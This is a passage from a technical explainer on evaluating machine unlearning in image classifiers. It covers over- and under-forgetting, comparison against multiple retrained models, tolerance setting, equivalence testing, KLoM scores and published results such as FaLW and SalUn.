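The other proposition states that an unlearning method with access only to the forget set is prone to severe over-forgetting. Yu and colleagues support it with the example of random labelling. Suppose the method relabels a picture of a cat as dog. Training then raises the raw score for dog. It also lowers the raw score for cat by an amount proportional to the current probability of cat. That amount shrinks as the probability falls, but reaches zero only when the probability does. The procedure doesn't use p_r, so it has no mechanism for stopping when the probability of cat reaches that value.

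Suppose the picture has raw scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse, and we relabel it as dog and apply each update directly to the raw scores with a step size of 1. (In a real network, the updates change the weights and only indirectly the scores.) The probability of cat falls from 0.84 to 0.53 after one step, 0.28 after two and 0.18 after three. If a retrained model gives cat a probability of 0.50, then at a tolerance of 0.05 the picture is under-forgotten at the start, faithfully forgotten after one step and over-forgotten after two. If the retrained model gives cat 0.20 instead, the picture is still under-forgotten after two steps and is faithfully forgotten after three.

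So the argument establishes that the procedure will go too far if it runs for long enough. It doesn't establish that a method will have gone too far by the time someone stops it, and the results in the same paper show that this often fails to happen. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and tested mildly long-tailed forget sets of five sizes. These are the forget accuracies, in percent:

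| Share of data forgotten | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.82 | 95.22 | 31.07 |
| 20% | 62.09 | 95.22 | 47.49 |
| 30% | 57.13 | 85.51 | 44.24 |
| 40% | 53.01 | 96.88 | 33.86 |
| 50% | 48.44 | 96.56 | 67.78 |

Gradient ascent's accuracy on the forget set is well above the retrained model's in every row, although the proposition predicts that it will be below, because the method uses only the forget set. When 10% of the data is to be forgotten, the unlearned model recognises 30 percentage points more of the forgotten images than the retrained model does. At least 30% of the forget set must therefore be images that only the unlearned model classifies correctly, and nearly all of them are probably under-forgotten. The paper reports the same four scores for gradient ascent at 10% and 20%, to two decimals, so one of those rows may be a copying error.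 The other rows also show gradient ascent above the retrained model.

Random labelling fits the prediction better. Its forget accuracy is far below the retrained model's in four of the five rows, but at 50% it too is above the retrained model's. These rows test the proposition less directly, because the version of random labelling that Yu and colleagues build FaLW on also trains on the retain set, and the baseline may have done so too.

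The gradient ascent results are most likely due to cautious tuning. Yu and colleagues ran the existing methods for 10 to 20 epochs and tuned the step size. A larger step would have lowered forget accuracy, but it would probably also have damaged performance on all other data, because gradient ascent doesn't train on the retained data. This appears to have happened in another of their experiments, which used a different network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. Gradient ascent had a forget accuracy of 58.67%, below the retrained model's 65.94%, but its retain accuracy was only 84.28%, compared with 100% for the retrained model.

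Access to the retain set doesn't prevent over-forgetting either. Yu and colleagues report that SalUn, which trains on the retain set throughout, gave forgotten samples lower probabilities than retraining did in several experiments with randomly chosen forget sets. Hayes and colleagues found signs of over-forgetting in a method that never trains on the forget set. They trained a language model to memorise 100 random strings of characters, then fine-tuned it on the retain set alone. Their membership inference attack was least successful after two epochs of fine-tuning, but by the tenth it worked as well as it had before unlearning. They attribute the attack's recovery to the model having changed so much that the forgotten strings stood out by their extremely high losses.

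Hayes and colleagues also tried to supply the missing stopping point. For each random string, they computed the average log-probability under models that had never trained on it. During unlearning, they left a string out of any update once its log-probability had fallen below that average, and they ended the run once they had excluded more than half of the strings. Many of the excluded strings kept losing probability anyway, and the attack was still over 75% accurate at the end. They suggest that the model was learning to give any random string a high loss, so the updates for some strings also affected the others. So knowing each sample's target isn't enough if a method can't keep the sample there.

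### Over-forgetting and "over-unlearning"

Under Definition 1, over-forgetting happens to samples in the forget set. Many papers use the similar term "over-unlearning" for damage to data the model was supposed to keep. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) defines over-unlearning as the removal of more information than expected, and tests two strategies that exploit it to make a model less useful.

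Wang and colleagues define under-unlearning as a forgotten sample's membership score staying above 0, and over-unlearning as a retained sample's score falling below 1. In practice, they flag forgotten samples above a threshold near 0 and retained samples below a threshold near 1. Both problems can occur in the same model because they concern different samples. Under Definition 1, by contrast, no single sample can be both under-forgotten and over-forgotten.

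Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, look for the damage close to the forget set. They study the removal of whole classes and find that many methods keep a high average accuracy on the retained classes but lose more accuracy on the retained images that most resemble the forgotten class. Their measure, OU@ε, doesn't need retained images. They alter each forgotten image slightly, by at most ε, usually to push it towards the boundary with another class. They then take the original model's probabilities for the altered image, remove the forgotten class, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and compare the result with the unlearned model's probabilities for the same image. If cat is the class to forget and the original model gave an altered image 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for horse, they compare the unlearned model's probabilities with 0.73 for dog and 0.27 for horse.

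OU@ε uses the original model as its reference. A model retrained without any cats might divide its probability for the same image between dog and horse very differently from the original, so an unlearned model that matched the retrained one exactly would score as damaged. The measure is reasonable for an owner who wants the rest of the model to stay as it was, but it can't show whether the result matches retraining.

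In Yu and colleagues' results, Boundary Shrinking, an existing method that shifts the model's decision boundaries, damaged performance on the retained data without visibly failing on the forget set. With 30% of CIFAR-100 to forget, its forget accuracy was 56.79%, close to the retrained model's 57.13%, but its retain accuracy was 58.94%, compared with 99.96% for the retrained model. Even if every forgotten sample had matched its target, the model would have been far less useful than the retrained one. The three outcomes in Definition 1 apply only to the forget set, so retain accuracy has to be reported separately.

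Papers use these terms inconsistently. Hayes and colleagues use "over-unlearning" for forgotten samples that stand out through extreme losses, which is close to over-forgetting in the sense of Definition 1. *Exploring Criteria of Loss* (2025), a paper on language models, instead uses "over-forgetting" for the damage gradient ascent does to a model's performance on other tasks. A claim that a method avoids over-forgetting can therefore mean that it leaves the forgotten samples at the right level of confidence, or that it preserves performance on other tasks. To tell which is meant, a reader has to check whether the measurements come from the forget set or from other data, and whether the comparison is with the retrained or the original model.

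## Retraining the reference models and setting the tolerance

Definition 1 uses a single number for the retrained model's probability for a sample, but this probability differs slightly with every retraining run. A deviation can therefore come from the unlearning method or from the random seed, the number that determines a run's starting weights and the order of its training images. To tell these two causes apart, an evaluator needs several retrained models and a tolerance that allows for how much their probabilities vary.

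### The procedure

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose the forget set and keep it fixed. Set aside test images that no model will train on.
2. Train several models on the retain set with the original recipe, each under a different seed.
3. Train several original models on all the data, again under different seeds, and run the unlearning method on each.
4. Record the true-class probability that every original, unlearned and retrained model gives to every forget, retain and test sample.

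Triantafillou and colleagues did essentially this in their competition. They trained equal numbers of original and retrained models and ran each unlearning method once from each original model.

The forget set has to stay fixed because the effect of removing one image can depend on which others are removed with it. In *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) object that evaluations which keep drawing new random forget sets hide these combined effects. However, a result from a fixed forget set holds only for that set. Georgiev and colleagues found most unlearning methods very sensitive to the choice of forget set, so they tested nine on CIFAR-10. Three were random, and six were groups of related images, such as dogs facing in a similar direction.

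When a model is retrained on less data, "the original recipe" can mean the same number of epochs or the same number of weight updates. Yu and colleagues retrained their models for 150 epochs in batches of 512 images, with a step size of 0.01 that they divided by 10 at epoch 90 and again at epoch 120. An epoch takes 98 updates on 50,000 images but only 49 on 25,000, so retraining on half the data for 150 epochs gives the model half as many updates. Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator should state which one they made, since fewer updates may change the model's confidence on every image.

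Step 3 is the one that researchers most often shorten. According to Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, the common practice is to train one original model and run the unlearning method on it several times. Repeating the unlearning shows how much the method's own randomness matters, but nothing about how the result depends on the original model. If an evaluator trains I originals and runs the method J times on each, the variance of the average score is

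(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J),

where σ²_train is the variance due to the original model's seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning seed. Raising J shrinks only the second term.

Lanyon and colleagues measured both variances with 75 original models and ten unlearning runs on each. One of their methods was UNSIR, which uses specially generated noise to damage the network's ability to recognize a class, then repairs its performance on the other classes. Its forget accuracy (here measured on test images of the forgotten class) had an average variance of 38.6 from training and 22.9 from unlearning, in squared percentage points. The average of ten unlearning runs from one original therefore has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the average of one run from each of ten originals. With a single original, even unlimited unlearning runs would not reduce the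 standard deviation below 6.2 points.

The number of originals needed depends heavily on the method. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that estimating forget accuracy to within one point, at 95% confidence, takes 1 original on average for random labelling and 184 for UNSIR. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, needs 1,749 in a version they had corrected but not retuned. Once corrected, that method is deterministic, so rerunning it on the same original gives the same result.

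Their experiments removed whole classes or subclasses and measured accuracy over whole sets, so the figures don't apply directly to single samples. But the problem also appears in language models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated an unlearning experiment with four seeds, and the results were similar for the first few steps, then steadily diverged.

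Step 3 can also leak information from the retrained models into the choice of settings. Georgiev and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each existing method on each forget set and reported the settings that came closest to the retrained models. This shows each method at its best, but someone using the method in practice has no retrained models to tune against. To test how well a method would work in practice, evaluators should choose its settings on a different forget set.

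In step 4, the raw scores are worth saving along with the probabilities, because they are needed to compute log-odds accurately when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Ten scores for each of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images take up only 2.4 megabytes per model. Random cropping and flipping should be off when the models make these predictions, because they would add noise unrelated to training.

### How much single samples vary between runs

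A retrained model is trained on neither the forgotten images nor the test images. Studies of how much predictions on test images vary from run to run therefore give a good idea of how much its probabilities for forgotten images will vary.

In the largest of these studies, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, so a typical run misclassified about 558 of the 10,000 test images, give or take 15. Results for single images were far less stable, with one image classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%.

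The total is steady because errors on different images are nearly independent, so that an unlucky result on one image usually comes with a lucky result on another. If ε_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong, independence implies that the variance of the error rate over n images is

(1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The probability that two runs differ in whether they get image i right is 2ε_i(1 − ε_i). Summed over all images, this means that two runs differ on about 420 images, even though their error totals typically differ by only about 20.

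Jordan's results are also a reason not to keep only the "best" retrained models. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Discarding the rest would shrink the sample without improving the reference.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, looked for the sources of this variation. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times under each of several conditions and counted the test images on which two runs predicted different classes. On CPUs with nothing held constant, two runs disagreed on 8.0% of the images, at an accuracy of about 91.7%. Starting from identical weights lowered the disagreement to 5.7%, and fixing only the order of the images left it at 7.9%. Fixing both brought it to zero on CPUs but only to 3.7% on GPUs, whose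 arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. So on GPUs, which most people use, an evaluator can't remove the noise by giving every run the same seed. The predicted probabilities also differed greatly between runs, so the disagreements weren't just near-ties.

Independently trained models disagree more often as the task gets harder. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites an approximate rule that two such models disagree about as often as each is wrong, which fits the 8.0% above. When Yu and colleagues used a balanced forget set from CIFAR-100, the retrained model misclassified about 41% of the forgotten images. If the rule holds there, a second retrained model would have disagreed with the first on roughly two in five of those images.

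Larger figures come from studies that change the training data as well as the seed, but those figures shouldn't be used to set a tolerance. The retain set doesn't change between retraining runs, so only the variation due to training itself matters. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), for example, in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of models on different random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine datasets, the two models' accuracies differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, and their predictions differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules.

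### Why one retrained model is a weak reference

Suppose ten retrained models give a forgotten picture these true-class probabilities:

0.48, 0.54, 0.56, 0.59, 0.61, 0.63, 0.66, 0.68, 0.70, 0.75.

The ten retrained models' values for the picture have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The unlearned model's value is 0.60, and the tolerance is 0.05. An evaluator who had trained only the first of the ten would find a deviation of +0.12 and call the picture under-forgotten, while one who had trained only the last would find a deviation of −0.15 and call it over-forgotten. For the same unlearned model, two of the ten possible references give under-forgetting, four give faithful forgetting and four give over-forgetting.

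If the probabilities that retrained models assign to a sample follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, the difference between two models' probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11. The two probabilities would differ by more than 0.05 about two times in three. With a tolerance of 0.05, even perfect unlearning would therefore usually fail a comparison with a single retrained model.

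Replacing p_r with the mean of several retrained models removes much of the noise in the reference, but not the noise in the unlearned model, which also comes from a single run. Another retrained model would still fall outside a tolerance of 0.05 around the mean of the ten on this picture more than half the time, so adding reference models alone can't fix a tolerance that is narrower than the natural variation between runs.

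### Three ways to set the tolerance

Definition 1 leaves the value of the tolerance open. There are three obvious candidates.

A fixed tolerance, such as 0.05 for every sample, is easy to explain and makes results comparable across studies, but it is arbitrary. If every retrained model classifies a picture with a probability between 0.985 and 0.995, an unlearned model could pass with a probability clearly outside that range. For the picture in the example, most retrained models would themselves fail.

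A multiple of the spread adapts to each sample. The appropriate quantity is a prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of one further retraining run. For n retrained models with mean m and standard deviation s, the 95% prediction interval is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a correction for having estimated s from few runs. For ten models t is 2.26, so the tolerance is 2.26 × 0.08 × 1.049, or about 0.19. The interval runs from 0.43 to 0.81. The unlearned model's 0.60 is inside it and counts as faithful, while 0.85 would be under-forgetting and 0.40 over-forgetting.

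The confidence interval for the mean, 0.62 ± 0.06, is easy to use by mistake. It describes how precisely the ten runs estimate the average for retrained models, and about half of all further retrained models would fall outside it.

The number of retrained models strongly affects the tolerance when it is small. With the same standard deviation of 0.08, the tolerances are:

| Retrained models | Multiple of the standard deviation | Tolerance |
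|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 4.97 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 2.14 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.16 |

Two retrained models are too few to set a useful tolerance, because it would be wider than the whole range of probabilities. Going from three models to ten halves the tolerance, but going from ten to a hundred narrows it only a little more. Fan and colleagues needed 43 minutes to retrain a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At that rate, ten models take about seven hours and a hundred take three days.

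The formula assumes a roughly normal distribution, which fits poorly when probabilities are crowded just below 1. We can instead compute the interval in log-odds and convert its ends back to probabilities, or use the lowest and highest retrained values as the limits. With the second method, the value from a further retrained model is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls outside the range of n earlier values with probability 2/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. This probability is 18% for ten models and drops to 5% with 39.

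The third candidate is a limit based on how large a difference would matter. An owner might decide that a difference of less than 0.10 in confidence does not affect how anyone uses the model's answers. For a privacy request, the relevant difference may be far smaller and is better expressed in log-odds. Such a limit is justified by its purpose, unlike a round number such as 0.05, but training noise may make it impossible to check with one unlearned model. In the example, retrained models often differ from their own mean by 0.10.

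A sound evaluation needs both the spread, to show whether a result is unusual for a retrained model, and the practical limit, to show whether a difference is large enough to matter. The cases where they conflict are the noisy samples discussed below.

### The control run and the original model

An evaluator can check any tolerance by retraining one more model with a new seed and, as a control, scoring it as if it were the unlearned model. Since this model is known to be right, every sample that fails is a false alarm.

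With 95% prediction intervals and a forget set of 5,000, the control run should flag about 250 samples even though nothing is wrong. An unlearned model with 250 flagged samples has therefore done as well as retraining by this measure, and it would be misleading to report that it "failed on 250 people's photographs." If the samples vary independently, the count should usually be between 220 and 280. Independence is a reasonable assumption for fully trained networks and random forget sets, but Jordan found that after only four epochs, some whole runs were better than others. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected under independence. Samples then fail together, so the count can vary much more.

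A control count of 500 instead of 250 would show that the intervals are too narrow. Where probabilities are close to 1, most false alarms will look like over-forgetting, because a run can fall far below the mean but only slightly above it. An evaluator who expects an even split between over- and under-forgetting could mistake these false alarms for a fault of the unlearning method.

The control model must not be one of the models that set the interval, because its own value would pull the mean towards it and widen the spread, making it more likely to fall inside. This doesn't have to require extra training, since each of ten retrained models can be scored against the other nine. That gives ten control runs and shows how much the count varies. The control run is even more important for a fixed tolerance, because nothing else shows how often correct unlearning would fail.

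The evaluator should run the original model through the same test to count the samples that were already faithful before unlearning. If 3,500 of the 5,000 forgotten samples were, an unlearned model with 4,000 faithful samples scores 80%, but the net gain is only 500. The evaluator should also compare which samples are faithful before and after unlearning, because a method may repair some and spoil others. Georgiev and colleagues included the original model in their comparison as "Do Nothing" and reported that earlier unlearning methods often did worse overall than this baseline.

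### Noisy samples and equivalence testing

A drawback of basing the tolerance on spread is that the test becomes easier to pass when the retrained models are less consistent on a sample. For example, suppose ten retrained models give two pictures the same mean probability of 0.50. For the first picture, the standard deviation is 0.02, so the tolerance is 0.05. For the second, it is 0.20, so the tolerance is 0.47 and any probability from 0.03 to 0.97 counts as faithful. An original model that gives the second picture 0.95 passes without any unlearning, even if it is that confident because it memorised the picture.

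The test can't decide this case from one unlearned model. A retrained model could well have given 0.95, so the result doesn't show a failure, but it isn't evidence of forgetting either. An evaluator can add a fourth label, "undecided", for samples whose prediction interval is wider than the practical limit allows. These may often include the samples that most need unlearning, because models tend to memorise atypical and ambiguous pictures, and retrained models may well disagree on those.

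Averaging over more unlearned models can settle some of these cases, because averages are less noisy than single runs. The result then shows whether the method matches retraining on average, not whether a particular model does. That is enough for a researcher comparing methods, but an organisation about to release one model needs to know whether that model matches.

For averages, the usual statistical test asks whether there is any difference. If it finds none, people often conclude that the two groups are the same, but the test may simply have had too few runs. Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof the other way round. The evaluator first sets the largest difference that would be acceptable, then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two means, and accepts a match only if the entire interval lies within that limit. (This is the same as running two one-sided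 tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.)

Here are three invented results for one picture, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both groups and a limit of 0.10:

| Unlearned and retrained models, each | Difference in means | 90% interval | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.10 | −0.04 to +0.24 | No | No |
| 10 | +0.03 | −0.03 to +0.09 | No | Yes |
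| 100 | +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.05 | Yes | Yes |

With three models in each group, the usual test finds no difference, although the true difference could be as large as 0.24, and with a hundred it finds a difference too small to matter. Only the equivalence test gives the right answer in both cases. It also fits the three outcomes of Definition 1. An interval entirely above +0.10 shows under-forgetting, an interval entirely below −0.10 shows over-forgetting, and an interval that crosses either limit leaves the sample undecided.

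Some benchmarks wrongly treat "no difference found" as a match. TOFU, a language-model benchmark that Lanyon and colleagues used, scores forgetting by the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set with the retrained model's. A higher p-value counts as better forgetting, but it can also be high because there are too few outputs to reveal a difference. The score was also unstable. When Lanyon and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five seeds, the results for some methods, including gradient ascent, covered nearly the full possible range.

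### Comparing whole distributions with KLoM

Two groups of models can have the same mean probability for a picture and still behave differently, for instance if one varies far more than the other. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) similarly notes that networks with nearly the same test accuracy may still differ significantly in their outputs. Georgiev and colleagues therefore proposed the KL divergence of margins (KLoM), which compares the full distributions for each sample. The margin is the log-odds of the true class, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

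Georgiev and colleagues compute KLoM from 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, each unlearned model starting from its own original. For one sample, they collect the 100 margins in each group, limit them to between −100 and 100 so that a few extreme values can't dominate, and sort them into a histogram with 20 bins. If P_b is the share of retrained models in bin b and Q_b the share of unlearned models, then

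KLoM = Σ P_b · log(P_b / Q_b),

summed over all bins. Identical histograms give 0. An empty bin would make the logarithm infinite or undefined, so they give it a share of 0.00001 instead. This caps the score. If all the retrained models are in one bin and all the unlearned models in another, KLoM is log(1/0.00001), or about 11.5, which the papers round to 12.

Anyone reproducing the measure needs to know where the bins are placed. If the 20 bins covered the whole range from −100 to 100, each would be 10 wide, and true-class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.9999 would fall into the same bin. So the bins presumably cover only the range of margins that occur for each sample.

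For two normal distributions, the KL divergence has an exact formula, which shows what KLoM responds to. With shifts measured in standard deviations of the retrained models' margins, it gives:

| Unlearned models compared with retrained models | Mean shift | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean, same spread | 0 | 0 |
| More confident | +1 | 0.50 |
| Less confident | −1 | 0.50 |
| Much more confident | +3 | 4.50 |
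| Same mean, twice the spread | 0 | 0.32 |
| Same mean, half the spread | 0 | 0.81 |

The last two rows show errors that a comparison of means would miss. The second and third rows show KLoM's main weakness here, which is that it has no sign. A score of 0.50 can mean that the method forgot too little or too much. The margins already computed are enough to fix this, by subtracting the retrained models' mean margin from the unlearned models' and reporting the shift next to KLoM. A positive shift points to under-forgetting and a negative one to over-forgetting. A shift near zero with a high KLoM means that the distributions differ in shape.

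KLoM also measures differences relative to the noise in a sample's margins. A shift of 1 in log-odds gives a KLoM of 0.5 if the margins have a standard deviation of 1, but reaches the cap if the standard deviation is 0.2. This makes KLoM suitable for judging whether someone could tell the two groups of models apart, but it doesn't show whether the difference would matter in use. Noisy samples get low scores with KLoM too.

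The order of the two distributions in the formula also makes KLoM lenient towards occasional failures to forget. Suppose the method matches retraining on a picture in 90% of its runs and leaves the picture fully remembered in the other 10%, at margins that no retrained model reaches. KLoM is then only −log(0.9), or about 0.1. Even if the method fails in half its runs, the score is only about 0.7. In the opposite case, where 10% of retrained models give a margin that no unlearned model does, the score is about 0.8. Occasional failures matter to the person in the picture because the organisation will release only one model. Counting how many unlearned models fall outside the retrained models' prediction interval would reveal these failures.

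The score has no natural pass mark. In one analysis, Georgiev and colleagues treated scores below 6 as approaching reasonable unlearning and called the threshold arbitrary. For normal distributions, a score of 6 corresponds to a shift of about 3.5 standard deviations, at which the two distributions barely overlap. A better standard is again a control run, which replaces the unlearned models with a second group of 100 retrained ones. Its score won't be exactly 0, because every retrained model that lands in a bin with no model from the other group adds about 0.07.

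Georgiev and colleagues summarise the per-sample scores by reporting the 95th percentile separately for the forget, retain and validation images, along with the average of the three percentiles. The 95th percentile can reveal bad results on little more than one sample in twenty, which an average over all the samples could hide. Because the comparison is with retrained models, a method can't score well by ruining the network, as it can in some attack-based tests.

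### Precomputed models

Most researchers won't train two hundred models for one forget set to test an idea. Data-Unlearn-Bench, by Rinberg and colleagues, provides the models and margins that don't depend on the unlearning method. For CIFAR-10, it includes at least 100 original models, plus at least 100 retrained models for each of ten forget sets. For Living-17, a subset of ImageNet with 17 classes of animals, it includes at least 100 original models, plus at least 100 retrained models for each of three forget sets. This replaces about 1,500 training runs.

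Users still have to run their own method on the original models, but a new method typically takes fewer than 100 lines of code. The software handles the unlearning runs, the margins and the KLoM scores. Rinberg and colleagues computed KLoM with between 2 and 100 models in each group and concluded that 100 is enough for a reliable result.

The margins are useful for more than KLoM. A margin φ converts back to a true-class probability by

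p = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ)),

so 1.69 becomes 0.844. From the stored margins alone, an evaluator can compute each forgotten sample's mean, standard deviation and prediction interval under retraining, score the original models, and hold out some of the retrained models for control runs. None of this requires training a single network.

The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists folders of retrained models for the ten CIFAR-10 forget sets but none for Living-17. It also describes the "train_logits" files as holding the raw scores for validation images and the "val_logits" files as holding those for training images, which looks like a mix-up. Counting the rows in each file will show which images it covers, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and only 10,000 others.

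The benchmark's intervals apply only to its own recipes. Its CIFAR-10 models are ResNet-9 networks, which are smaller than the ResNet-18 used in many unlearning papers. The benchmark builds on experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, who trained their ResNet-9 models for just 24 epochs. A larger network or a longer run may change a forgotten picture's probability and its spread, so anyone who changes the network, the recipe or the forget set has to retrain the reference models.

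## Counting the outcomes over a whole forget set

Definition 1 gives one outcome and one signed deviation for each forgotten sample. For a forget set of 5,000 samples, an evaluator has to summarize 5,000 such results without letting opposite errors cancel. A good summary gives the share of samples with each outcome and the size of the deviations in each direction, first for the whole set, then by class and by difficulty.

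Here is an invented summary for 5,000 forgotten samples, with tolerances from 95% prediction intervals and a control run on one more retrained model.

| | Original model | Unlearned model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-forgotten | 1,500 (30%) | 600 (12%) | 130 (2.6%) |
| Faithful | 3,500 (70%) | 3,700 (74%) | 4,750 (95%) |
| Over-forgotten | 0 | 700 (14%) | 120 (2.4%) |
| Mean deviation | +0.14 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
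| 5th percentile of deviation | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.12 |
| 95th percentile of deviation | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.11 |

The unlearned model has 1,300 samples outside their tolerance, compared with 250 for the control, even though its mean deviation of −0.01 suggests near-perfect unlearning. The percentiles show that one sample in twenty is at least 0.35 too confident and another one in twenty is at least 0.38 not confident enough. A percentile of the absolute deviation would merge these two groups.

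Counting how samples moved between outcomes can explain why the number of faithful samples has risen by only 200. Suppose that of the 1,500 samples under-forgotten at the start, the method brought 850 to their targets, left 600 too high and pushed 50 too low. Suppose it also pushed too low 650 of the 3,500 samples that were already faithful. Then 650 of the 700 over-forgotten samples had needed no unlearning.

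The 95th percentile also matters for KLoM scores. Georgiev and colleagues tried to predict the retrained model's outputs from each forgotten image's effect on itself, ignoring its effect on other images. This worked for random forget sets but not for groups of related images, and the errors were most visible in the 95th percentile. Even that percentile leaves out the worst 5%, or 250 photographs in a forget set of 5,000, so the most extreme cases are worth inspecting individually.

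The retain set needs a separate summary. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the directions in which unlearning and retraining change a model, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). SCRUB scored 0.925 on the forget set but −0.280 on the retain set. A second retrained model scored 0.956 on the forget set and 0.543 on the retain set, so even correct unlearning would score below 1 on the retain set, but its score would not be negative.

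### Opposite errors in published results

Papers rarely publish counts of the three outcomes, so readers usually have to work from accuracies. The difference in forget accuracy between two models is

(share that only the unlearned model gets right) − (share that only the retrained model gets right).

A difference of zero can therefore mean that both shares are zero or that both are 20%. The difference also doesn't reflect changes in confidence that don't change the predicted class.

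Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second problem in *PeriUn*, where they tested SalUn on random forget sets of 3,000 images. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, SalUn's forget accuracy was 73.20%, only about 3 points below the retrained model's 76.15%. But a confidence-based membership inference attack classified 91.79% of the forget set as unseen data after SalUn, compared with 46.07% after retraining.

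These figures imply that for at least 65% of the forget set (73.20 + 91.79 − 100), SalUn's model predicted the right class but the attack classified the image as unseen. For the retrained model, that share is at most 46%. SalUn probably lowered the model's confidence too far on many images that the model still classified correctly. But the attack learns a separate cutoff for each model from that model's outputs on retained and test images, so some of the gap may instead come from changed outputs on the retained images.

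Yoo and colleagues' method, PeriUn, applies an existing unlearning method to only the forget-set samples on which the original model was least confident. When they applied SalUn to the least confident 30%, forget accuracy was 76.22%, almost exactly the retrained model's. But the attack classified only 33.84% of the forget set as unseen, 12 points fewer than for the retrained model. This suggests under-forgetting, probably because the model stayed too confident on some of the 70% that PeriUn left out.

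Yoo and colleagues summarise accuracy with the Tug-of-War score, which Zhao and colleagues introduced. For each of the forget, retain and test sets, the score takes 1 minus the absolute difference in accuracy from the retrained model. It then multiplies the three results and scales the product so that a perfect match scores 100. SalUn scored 94.58 on CIFAR-100, despite a gap of nearly 46 points on the attack. Like the average gap, the score doesn't show whether the unlearned model was above or below the retrained one.

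### FaLW's results on long-tailed forget sets

Yu and colleagues provide the most detailed published evidence on how errors differ between classes. They found that random samples of CIFAR-100 are close to balanced across classes. But someone who closes a shopping account asks to delete data concentrated in the few categories that interested them. To imitate such requests, they chose 30% of CIFAR-100 to forget, with the number of images from class k proportional to k^(−γ). They then compared the retrained ResNet-18 with ones unlearned by SalUn and by FaLW.

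SalUn's forget accuracy starts below the retrained model's and ends above it:

| Imbalance γ | Retrained (%) | SalUn (%) | Difference (points) | SalUn's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.11 | 56.93 | −2.18 | 1.55 |
| 1/4 | 57.13 | 55.19 | −1.94 | 1.54 |
| 1/3 | 56.29 | 54.00 | −2.29 | 1.54 |
| 1/2 | 50.36 | 48.47 | −1.89 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 19.30 | 21.75 | +2.45 | 2.04 |
| 3/2 | 4.43 | 5.75 | +1.32 | 1.22 |
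| 2 | 1.82 | 4.79 | +2.97 | 2.29 |

Yu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from over-forgetting to under-forgetting. The shift is not visible in the average gap, which is nearly the same at γ = 1/2 (1.19) and γ = 3/2 (1.22) even though the errors on the forget set have opposite signs.

Part of the shift was unavoidable, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and a forget set of 15,000 must draw on at least 30 classes. At γ = 3/2 the formula would take over 6,000 images from the largest class, so Yu and colleagues must have capped the numbers somehow. The most affected classes have then probably almost disappeared from the retain set. As a result, at γ = 2 a method can be at most 1.82 points too low, but it can be too high by far more.

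Yu and colleagues also divide the classes into head, middle and tail groups, according to how many of their images are in the forget set. For FaLW, they report the difference from the retrained model's accuracy in each group. They do this with and without the "balance factor", which makes FaLW react more strongly in classes with few forgotten samples:

| γ | Balance factor | Whole forget set | Head | Middle | Tail |
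|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | No | +0.18 | +0.51 | −9.98 | −12.19 |
| 3/2 | Yes | +0.20 | +0.69 | −8.04 | −9.46 |
| 2 | No | +1.08 | +1.22 | −12.56 | −18.76 |
| 2 | Yes | +1.14 | +1.33 | −10.71 | −13.04 |

At γ = 3/2, the complete method is 0.20 points above the retrained model over the whole forget set, but 9.46 points below it in the tail classes. The head classes must supply about 95% of the samples for the group figures to give this average, so a small positive error there outweighs large negative errors elsewhere. An evaluator who looked only at the overall gap would remove the balance factor, because it raises that gap from 0.18 to 0.20 points, even though it reduces the tail error by 2.73 points.

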